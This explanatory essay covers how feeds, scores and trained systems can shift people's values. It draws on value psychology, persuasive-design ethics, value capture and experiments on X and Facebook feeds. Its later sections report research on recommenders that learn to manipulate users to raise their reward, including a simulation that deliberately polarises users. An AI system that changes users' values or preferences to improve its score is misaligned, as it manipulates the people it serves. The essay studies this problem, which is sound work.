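# How technology can manipulate human values, and how to recognise it

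## What does it mean to change someone's values?

Some technologies influence people more deeply than others. A shop's website may affect a single purchase, while a news feed or chatbot that someone uses daily for years might affect their idea of a good life. Psychologists measure what people care about and how it changes. Philosophers ask when it is wrong to change it, and some computer scientists worry that software built to satisfy people may also learn to change them. All of this work depends on an account of what values are.

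Suppose a shopping app with a social feed sends a user a discount that expires in an hour, and she buys a jacket. Over the following months, the feed shows her one brand so often, on people she admires, that she picks it over its rivals whenever she can. After two years of posting outfits and counting the reactions, she has come to care more about status than about friendship. This last change shows in choices unrelated to clothes. She takes a job for its title, and she misses a friend's birthday for a party with more important guests.

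The purchase is a choice, one act on one occasion. It may rest on a belief, which is a view about what is true, such as that the discount will really expire. Her habit of picking the brand expresses a preference, a ranking of particular options. Her liking for it is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of a specific thing. She can like two brands equally without preferring either. A value is a lasting standard, held across situations, by which a person judges what matters. Preferences can change while values stay the same, since she could drop the brand next year and still care just as much about status. But a change in her values will eventually alter many of her preferences, including some unrelated to the app.

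### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom H. Schwartz developed the most widely used psychological theory of values. In a short summary of it, Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs, tied to emotion, about desirable goals that motivate action. They serve as standards for judging actions, people and events, and they apply across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern particular objects or acts. Each person ranks values by importance, and the trade-off between competing values guides behaviour. People tend to notice their values only when a decision brings two of them into conflict.

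Schwartz identifies ten basic values, which he derives from the needs of people as biological organisms, the demands of social interaction, and the survival of groups. Nine of them fall into four higher-order groups:

| Higher-order group | Basic values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (excitement, novelty, challenge) |
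| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status, control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms); tradition (respect for the customs of a culture or religion) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

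Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement.

The theory arranges these values in a circle, with values that have compatible goals next to each other and those with conflicting goals opposite. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives the example of someone who seeks personal success, which helps them pursue power but is likely to get in the way of helping others. He reports evidence for the same structure in samples from 67 nations, although people within them differ a great deal in which values they put first. The circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, so the borders between values are partly a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later divided it more finely,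 into 19 values, and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries.

In these terms, the app's user has moved from benevolence towards power, which is almost opposite it on the circle. According to the theory, pursuing power will often require her to act against benevolence, so she has done more than add a new interest to her old ones.

Psychologists commonly measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, rather than stating their own values outright. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes an item from the revised version: "It is important to her to care for nature". The scale runs from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). The revised version has 57 descriptions, three for each of the 19 values.

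Most people find most values desirable, and some people rate everything highly. Researchers therefore often subtract each person's average rating from her rating for each value. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* uses this method with a shorter German version of the questionnaire. If a woman's ratings average 4.2 across the whole questionnaire and 5.0 on the items for one kind of benevolence, her priority for it is +0.8. These differences are her value priorities, the relative weight she gives to different values at that moment.

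Because the subtraction makes the scores average zero, a gain for one value always shows up as a loss in at least one other. If the user rated one of the 19 values a full point higher and changed no other answers, her priority for each of the remaining 18 would fall by about a twentieth of a point. A small drop in her score for friendship therefore doesn't necessarily mean that she cares less about her friends.

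### How stable values are

A value shift is any change in a person's values or value priorities, whatever its cause. Some shifting is normal. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 and over for 12 years. It compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and at the end, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.61. Generational averages ranged from 0.48 for Millennials, the youngest generation in the panel, to 0.64 for Baby-boomers.

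Leijen and colleagues also asked whether people who valued something more than others did at the start still did so later. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive survey waves, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation therefore appeared by the next wave. This suggests that much of the apparent change is measurement error in the questionnaire or temporary fluctuation, and that lasting change in adults is slower than the raw figures imply.

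*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 19 publications, also found that values are moderately to highly stable over time, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that the values people hold most important tend to change least. So if friendship had been among the app user's highest values, a shift away from it would be more surprising than a shift in a value she had never much cared about.

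People's values often change because their circumstances do. According to Schwartz, people typically give more importance to values they can easily attain and less to those they are blocked from pursuing. For example, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more. Power and security are exceptions, and become more important to people when they are hard to get. Sudden threats can also temporarily change people's priorities. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* cites a study of Finnish adolescents in which the importance of security rose significantly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then soon returned to its earlier level.

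A person's values can shift temporarily and still be stable. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, describes a value as a tendency whose importance varies within a range rather than staying fixed. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, similarly distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgment, which depend on context. A shift in these momentary priorities can still matter, because they best predict the choice a person is about to make.

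### Changing values on purpose

Rahman and colleagues tested conversations with AI chatbots and compared their results with earlier experiments in which psychologists tried to change people's values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 such experiments from 14 articles. Most found a significant change in the importance people gave to the target values. The average effect was small to medium in the articles that reported its size.

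The methods varied widely. Maio and colleagues had 175 British students rank their values, then showed them a fake ranking, supposedly from their peers, with one group of values at the top. The students read a short essay about those values and wrote down why they might matter to their peers. Those values became more important to the students and the opposite ones less important, as the circle predicts. Other researchers had people think about their own death, which made benevolence more important to them. Blankenship and Wegener gave students a message attacking equality, after which the students rated equality less favourably than a control group did.

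One explanation for results like the last is that many values are truisms. People absorb them from those around them, rarely hear anyone challenge them, and so never build up arguments for them. When someone does attack one of these values, they have little to say in reply. Bernard, Maio and Olson tested whether thinking through the arguments beforehand would help. They had students work through reasons for or against equality before reading an essay that attacked it. Afterwards, these students considered equality more important than a control group did, by a bit over half a standard deviation.

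Such changes can last for weeks or months, but some fade. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv designed a 30-minute session to make Israeli students care more about others. The students read evidence on the benefits of helping, recalled a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. In a group of 36, the importance of self-transcendence values rose by about half a standard deviation. In another experiment, the effect was still detectable four weeks later. Hirose asked Japanese participants to imagine how it would feel to fulfil each of their values. The importance of values rose at once, but after three months the rise persisted for only three values.

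Those are the only two studies in the review that followed participants long enough to distinguish lasting change from temporary change, and Russo and colleagues consider it an open question whether the changes last. They also warn that most participants were undergraduates and that journals may have left failed experiments unpublished. The largest effects came from a simulated space mission that confined four people for 180 days, with no control group. All these results rely on self-reports, and a student who has just written an essay praising kindness may feel some pressure to sound kind. The experiments are good evidence that a short, deliberate intervention can change the priorities people report, but much weaker evidence that it can change their values permanently.

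Everyday technology can repeat a cue far more often than these experiments did, which may matter a great deal. In Bardi and Goodwin's model of value change, a cue such as a song can bring a value to mind automatically, but the effect fades unless the cue recurs or the person consciously reconsiders what matters to them. A laboratory session lasts half an hour, while an app can supply the same cue several times a day for years. No experiment in the review tested repetition like that.

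### Kinds of influence

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons and evidence and letting them judge for themselves. Coercion means using force or threats to leave a person no acceptable alternative to complying. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Persuasive technology is technology designed to change attitudes or behaviour. Examples include a step counter that repeatedly reminds its owner to walk and the app with the expiring discount.

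An engineered update is a value shift that another agent planned, or that a system causes because its designers or its training optimised it to do so. The term covers shifts caused by Arieli's session and by a school's teaching of tolerance, so it implies no blame. It excludes values a person picks up by accident, from a book or a move abroad. If the app's designers never intended their user to care more about status, and nothing in the software's training favoured that outcome, her value shift is not an engineered update.

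Engineered updates range from everyday cases to imaginary ones. A planned argument is at the mild end. For example, a speaker who wants listeners to care more about animals gives honest reasons that they can examine and reject. The invented peer ranking in Maio's experiment is further along the range because the students reasoned from a false premise.

Conditioning goes further still. Someone repeatedly pairs an act or an object with a reward or a punishment until the response comes without thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups conditioning with hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as methods that people imagine bypass reason altogether. It adds that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well these methods work.

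The most extreme form is global manipulation, the encyclopedia's term for reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, for instance by brain surgery or supernatural means. Philosophers invented such cases to argue about free will, and few have asked how they relate to everyday guilt trips and flattery. A person whose whole mind has been rewritten by someone else may endorse all her new values, so her endorsement alone cannot show that nothing went wrong.

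### Serving values or changing them

Much of the software that might produce engineered updates learns its behaviour through training. Developers choose a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that follows the system's actions. For a feed, the reward might be the minutes a user spends watching. For a chatbot, it is often based on human approval. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, train a second model to predict these judgments, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the second model rates highly. In both cases, the procedure favours any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not the developers anticipated it.

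Suppose developers judge a system by how well it satisfies the user's values. Say the app's user gives friendship a weight of 0.7 and status a weight of 0.3, and the app provides 2 points of friendship and 8 of status. Her satisfaction is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8, or 3.8. If the developers improved the app so that it provided 5 points of friendship, her satisfaction would rise to 5.9. If they left the app unchanged but her weights were swapped, with 0.3 on friendship and 0.7 on status, her satisfaction would rise to 6.2.

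The numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is general. A system judged by how well it satisfies someone's values can score well by serving those values or by changing them, and people cannot tell which from the score alone. Asking the user would not help much, because after the shift she could sincerely say that the app suits her better than it used to.

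## How do feeds, scores and interface design change what people value?

Engineers designed software to change people long before they trained any software on human approval. In 1997, researchers at a conference on human-computer interaction named this field "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". B. J. Fogg of Stanford University, who supplied many of the field's early definitions, defines persuasion in *Persuasive Computers* (1998) as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts.

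Persuasion requires an intention, so a rainstorm doesn't persuade people, even though it may make them buy umbrellas. Since computers have no intentions of their own, Fogg argues, a device is persuasive only if someone intends it to persuade. That person may be the designer, someone who gives the device to another person, or the user herself, as when a dieter buys a calorie counter. Fogg's examples include a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a set zone, and a cartoon character that praises children for eating vegetables.

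Fogg advised the new field to judge its products by behaviour. Behaviour is thought to be harder to change than attitudes, and researchers can measure it without relying on what people say about themselves. The advice was sensible, but a designer who measures only behaviour will not notice if a product also changes what its users care about.

Within a year, *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) proposed eight ethical principles for designers. Designers should not build a persuasive product with a motive or intended outcome that would be wrong for a human persuader. The product should respect privacy and never misinform. Designers should answer for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted, even unintended ones. If a slot machine entices people to gamble away their savings, the responsibility lies with its makers, its buyers and the gamblers,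 not with the machine.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's "golden rule" forbids designers to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. Their own hard case is a father who smokes a pack a day and designs something to make his son quit, though he would refuse such persuasion himself. Because he breaks the rule for a good end, they treat violating any of their principles as a risk factor that calls for closer scrutiny. The rule is also too permissive about values, since a designer who already cares deeply about follower counts would happily consent to be persuaded to care about them.

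The principle of disclosure has a similar gap. Designers should reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where this would seriously undermine "an otherwise ethical goal", and the designer usually judges whether the goal is ethical. Spahn (2011), in *And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion…?*, instead used discourse ethics, which derives moral rules from what honest communication requires.

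### Habits, defaults, comparison and selection

A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays. In the 1950s, the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food on the same kind of schedule, after a varying number of pecks. The birds pecked fast and kept going long after the food stopped. Social apps can produce the same pattern, whether or not anyone planned it. Suppose the woman with the shopping app has posted an outfit. Usually she checks her phone and finds nothing new, but sometimes she finds thirty reactions. Because the next check might turn up reactions, finding nothing gives her little reason to stop. Eventually a buzz or a dull moment leads her to check without deciding to.

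People can have a habit without valuing it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, admit that one of them installed screen-time warnings and happily dismisses them, while the other deleted email from a phone and now logs in through the browser. Both still seem to want to use their phones less. For a habit to change a value, something else has to happen. Bardi and Goodwin's model suggests that a recurring cue might contribute by keeping the same value in mind. Each time the woman checks her phone, she sees a count of reactions, which is a small reminder of status.

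Defaults work by making one option effortless. X, formerly Twitter, shows people a feed ranked by an algorithm unless they choose a chronological one, which lists posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that 76% of its sample of active American users used the algorithmic feed in 2023. Some of them would have picked it anyway, so the default accounts for only part of that figure.

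Obstructive design makes an option harder to choose, or makes it look harder, when a company doesn't want people to choose it. Fogg gives the example of a program that seems to require registration before it will install, so that people hand over personal information. Philosophers disagree about when such designs are manipulative, and some laws restrict the deceptive ones. Obstructive designs probably affect values indirectly. A default setting can determine which feed someone reads for years, and what she reads there may then influence her values.

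People judge how well they are doing partly by comparing themselves with others, as the psychologist Leon Festinger argued in 1954. Public counts of likes and followers make the comparison quick, and a ranked feed skews it towards popular posts. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the posts that participants would see under each of X's settings. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the algorithmic one. Someone whose posts usually get 30 likes would seem fairly ordinary in the first feed and a failure in the second.

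Comparison also gives people an idea of what others care about. In Maio's experiment, showing students a fake ranking of their peers' values helped change the values they reported. A feed full of admired people showing off clothes may give a similar impression of what everyone values, without anyone having to fake the evidence.

A typical feed algorithm starts with far more posts than anyone could read. It predicts how likely the user is to like, share or linger over each one, combines these predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Her reactions then become data for the next round of predictions. This selection can mislead her even if every post is true. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, news organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological version and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The share from entertainment accounts rose from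 42.4% to 51.6%, and the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. A user who relies on her feed to judge which problems are urgent could reach different conclusions from the two versions.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's long-planned European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, who both wore Fitbits, or step-counting wristbands. The two friends would not go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but put steps first because the number was clearer than anything competing with it.

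Nguyen calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of some value, typically one that is simplified, standardised or expressed as a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant part of her life. In a more recent formulation, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen lists technologies alongside institutions as sources of the simplified version.

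Someone might buy a Fitbit for her health, meaning that she wants to feel good in her body, move without clumsiness, and undo the effects of too many hours at a laptop. These goals are hard to aim at on a busy day, so she aims for 10,000 steps. After a few months, she asks herself whether she is happier and her body works better. If not, she drops the target or adds others. Nguyen doesn't count this as capture, because the step count is only a stand-in and she still decides by her fuller idea of health.

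Now suppose she stops asking. She walks on sore knees to reach her total, and she gives up a swimming class because her wristband doesn't count it. When she wonders whether she is getting healthier, she looks at her weekly average. The score began as a way to pursue health and has become her test of whether she has achieved it. Nguyen has heard many people say they bought such a device for health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal.

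Value capture may not change the values a person states. In what Nguyen calls wholesale capture, she would describe her values differently than before. In application capture, she would still say that she cares about health, but she would decide what to do about it by her step count. The Portrait Values Questionnaire relies on self-reports, so it might detect wholesale capture but miss application capture entirely. To detect application capture, a researcher would have to watch what people give up for the score.

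Scores attract people partly because numbers are familiar, and Nguyen points to evidence that people tend to trust information more when it is easy to process. Scores are also easy to explain to others, whereas it can be exhausting to explain why a sour cabbage casserole is comforting. They bring the pleasure of games into ordinary life, because players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done it. This clarity also makes it easier for people to rank their achievements against other people's.

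According to Nguyen, the harm is that captured values fit the person poorly. People find out which values suit them by living with them and noticing whether they feel engaged or miserable. Nguyen felt dread when trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale in rock climbing, and found that climbing elegantly, with as much control as possible, was a far better goal. Someone whose values have been captured doesn't make such adjustments, and she can't change how a Fitbit counts steps or how a platform counts likes. Nguyen doubts that better metrics would solve this, because large institutions need measures that very different people can apply in the same way. Such measures leave out whatever depends on context, even when the institution means well.

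People often want to be captured. They buy a Fitbit because they know the score will get them off the sofa, which in Fogg's terms makes it a device they use to persuade themselves. Nguyen accepts this and does not claim that capture is always wrong, but argues that consent doesn't make the values fit any better. Nguyen also doesn't object to getting values from other people, as everyone does, since a friend who introduces someone to jazz expects her to develop her own taste in it.

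It is less certain how common capture is. Nguyen considers it well documented, relying mainly on a study of US law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. In online discussions, most applicants seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school, whereas earlier applicants had weighed the missions of different schools. But employers also care about rankings, so applicants may chase them for practical reasons. The United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life is a clearer example, because governments became very invested in their positions even though no concrete reward depended on them. These examples are good evidence that scores can take over people's goals, but they can't show what the same people would have valued without the scores.

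### Influence that nobody intended

Fogg's definition and most rules about persuasion leave out influence that nobody intends. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that they therefore miss much of what technologies do. In his account, technologies mediate moral perception, meaning they help determine what people notice as morally important and which choices they think they face.

His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The image shows the fetus apart from the woman's body, which encourages parents to see it as a separate individual. The scan can also reveal signs of disease, so the fetus becomes a possible patient and its parents must decide what to do about the result. Once the scan is routine, declining it is also a decision. The scan can have these effects even if no engineer intended to change how people think about pregnancy.

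Feeds may work in the same way. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that the manipulation produced by maximising engagement emerges from a whole system, and that nobody can trace it to one person's intentions.

If Verbeek is right, no design is neutral. An app that displays follower counts draws attention to popularity, and one that hides them draws attention to something else, perhaps the comments. Anyone who says a feed changed its users' values must therefore name the alternative they are comparing it with. The baseline, or the course those values would otherwise have taken, will differ between a chronological feed and no feed at all. Some designs can still be better than others, and designers can't excuse a harmful one by saying that every design influences people. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander already held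 designers at fault for unintended harm that they could have predicted.

Verbeek's example is better evidence that technology changes what people perceive than that it changes what they value. Parents who see a scan may be applying values they already had to a new situation. Showing that the technology changed their values would require measuring those values.

### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have tested feeds mainly for their political effects, and the best-known experiments measured feelings and attitudes rather than values. Academics ran several of these with Meta on its platforms during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a chronological one. They spent much less time on the platforms. They also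 saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so a chronological feed is hardly neutral. The experiment detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Two related experiments also found no change in people's political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports on the first, in which some of 23,377 American adults saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics between 24 September and 23 December 2020. The second experiment reduced the number of reshared posts.

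These null results should be taken seriously because the interventions changed what people saw on the platforms they normally used, and the like-minded-sources experiment had a large sample and ran for three months. They count against the idea that feeds continually sustain people's political views, so that a different ranking would quickly change them. But the participants already had accounts, friends and opinions, so the experiments couldn't measure how the feed had affected them when they first joined.

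*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that changed the feed more selectively. It studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds without X's involvement. A language model marked political posts that expressed several forms of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. Feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved the marked posts down for some participants and added more such posts for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

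In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with the controls, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

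Other outcomes changed little. People felt angrier or sadder while they scrolled through the more hostile feed, but surveys after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. According to the preprint, changing the feed also had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, which suggests that a platform could show less hostile content without losing much engagement. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no change to their experience, so the influence was largely covert. The experiment measured feelings towards a group of people, and its last survey came the day after it ended, so it can't show whether anyone came to value tolerance or loyalty differently, or how long the extra warmth lasted.

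Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. They then compared people who had the same feed setting before the study, so they could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

Turning on the algorithmic feed made political attitudes more conservative. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The effect on an index of all such attitudes was small,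 at 0.12 standard deviations. It seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, even though this comparison involved 3,759 people. Turning it on or off did not change which party people identified with, their hostility towards the other party, or their wellbeing.

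The policy questions come closest to measuring values, but answers to them can also change for other reasons. Someone who moves crime up her list of issues may have come to care more about security, one of Schwartz's ten basic values, or she may care about it as much as before but now believe that crime is rising. A value questionnaire before and after the seven weeks would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

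Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off partly to whom people follow. Switching it on led people to follow more conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not. The same explanation would also help explain why the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds found no change in attitudes. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default, perhaps in their desire for control, and so react differently to the same posts.

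If the first explanation is right, a few weeks of ranking can determine what someone sees long after she turns the ranking off. The accounts she followed in those weeks could then supply the recurring cues in Bardi and Goodwin's model.

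## Why would a system trained to satisfy people learn to change them?

The experiment on X's feed showed that switching on an algorithm can change people's political attitudes. It could not show why an algorithm would come to favour content that changes those attitudes, and X's engineers need not have intended this. A system can raise its score by serving people or by changing them, and whether training favours changing them depends partly on the length of time the score covers.

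### A feed over ten days

Suppose a feed can show a new user either varied posts or posts that provoke outrage. In this invented example, varied posts score 0.6 points for engagement every day. Outrage posts score only 0.5 on the first day, but each day of exposure makes her a little more responsive to them, which raises the next day's score by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.9.

A system that optimises one day's engagement picks varied posts, because 0.6 beats 0.5. It makes the same choice the next day, since she still hasn't seen any outrage. A system that optimises a longer period compares totals:

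| Days counted | Varied posts | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Outrage posts do worse than varied posts for the first two days and equally well on the third. By the fifth day they have made up the earlier loss, and from the sixth day on they are ahead overall.

Many reinforcement learning systems have no fixed end date. Instead, their developers choose a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each day counts compared with the day before. At 0, only today counts. If d is the discount factor and the feed runs indefinitely, the system chooses outrage when 0.05 × (d + d² + … + d⁸) is greater than 0.1, the points it gives up at the start. This is true when d is above about 0.68, so the system would choose outrage if tomorrow had 70% of today's weight, but not if it had 60%.

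The designers in this example asked for engagement, and the training procedure found the posts that produced the most of it. Nobody intended to change the user. She may have formed a habit or a preference, or she may have come to care less about treating opponents fairly, but we can't tell which from the score. If her values did shift, the ten-day system produced an engineered update, because its training favoured that outcome.

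### What creates an influence incentive

The ten-day system has an influence incentive, meaning its objective gives it a higher score for changing the person it serves. A system has this incentive when it can affect the person, her later state affects its score, and training rewards long-run or repeated results.

If any one of these conditions were missing, the system in the example would go back to showing varied posts. If exposure had no effect on the user, outrage would stay at 0.5. If the company ignored her reactions and scored posts by an editor's fixed ratings, her growing taste for outrage would not raise the system's score. If training counted each day separately, the system would avoid outrage because of the first day's loss. The change in the user must also raise the score. If people tired of outrage, the system would do better by avoiding it.

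In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) draw these conditions as a causal diagram. One arrow runs from a recommendation to the user's interests, another from her interests to her later behaviour, and a third from her behaviour to the system's reward. They call it user tampering when a system learns to increase its reward by changing the user's interests in this way. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can change the user and doing so would increase its reward.

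A system "exploits" tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. In that world, the ten-day system would show varied posts, so showing outrage instead counts as exploitation.

A system can learn to change users without having any concept of their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her interests affect the reward even though they aren't in the data, and a system can learn that certain sequences of posts lead to higher reward without representing why.

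### How training can reveal a hidden incentive

A system can have an incentive to influence people without ever acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes, as when a feed alters the users whose clicks it must predict. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the system would not learn the behaviour even with ample capacity and experience. The one-day system's incentive to show outrage is present but hidden.

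They then asked whether a different training method could reveal it. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it ought to defect. If it cooperates, something in the training has made it act for the sake of later rounds.

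Under ordinary training, the programs almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the speed of learning. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. A learner that happened to cooperate did better later, so the procedure was more likely to copy it. Selection therefore rewarded later results, even though no single learner was optimising for them.

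Even Q-learning, a standard technique that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed. It led to cooperation 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too counted only the current round's reward. A program that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. As a result, the estimated value of cooperating can include rewards that the current cooperation didn't cause.

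Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed whose only task was to predict clicks. Showing a type of article always increased a user's interest in it, and users came back less often when the feed matched their interests poorly. With population-based training, the feed's predictions improved faster, and users' interests drifted sooner and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a system must be fairly good at its task before it can benefit from changing people.

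The researchers built the effect of articles on interests into the simulation, so the simulation is not evidence that real articles have that effect. It does show that changing the training method can increase the drift while the performance measure stays the same. A company that checked only that measure would miss the increase.

### Why removing the incentive is not enough

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated feed.

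Even if a system's incentive to change people's values were completely removed, it could still change them by accident. As Krueger and colleagues point out, having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them.

In the ten-day example, suppose the one-day system shows outrage for three days by chance, perhaps because a big news story has pushed everything else out. On the fourth day outrage would earn 0.65, which beats 0.6, so the system chooses it from then on. Training never rewarded the change in the user, and the system never looked beyond a single day.

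Real recommenders can prolong a temporary push in a similar way. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign had lasting effects on people's feeds because the recommender learned from their responses to it. The campaign may have revealed interests that users already had, rather than changing the users. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a subject rarely shows it to them, so it gets little evidence of its mistake.

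An incentive to preserve values would also cause problems, because a system with a strong incentive of this kind might hide good arguments from its users. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans see a related difficulty in one proposed remedy, which rewards a recommender for the engagement predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. Her actual clicks would no longer count, so the recommender would get no reward for changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics on her own, a recommender relying on an outdated model would keep showing her very little political content. To avoid this, designers would need to know how her preferences would have developed without the system, which is the baseline problem again.

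### User tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their idea on a simulated recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It received a reward for each click. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The simulation assumed that posts from the opposing side would gradually make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This assumption has some support from studies they cite, in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

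After training by Q-learning, the recommender showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which helped to identify them. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they seldom clicked on these. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more than they would have at the start. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the simulation did not allow to be polarised, received centrist posts. The recommender used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

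The middle stage, when a quarter of the recommendations were posts the user disliked, is the best evidence of tampering. Showing her those posts would serve no purpose if the recommender were optimised only for clicks based on her existing preferences.

But the extra reward was small. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a crude rule that chose at random for ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and the rule earned similar rewards. They find it worrying that training repeatedly led to the harmful strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could give up tampering and lose little, at least in a world as simple as this one.

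### From approval to sycophancy

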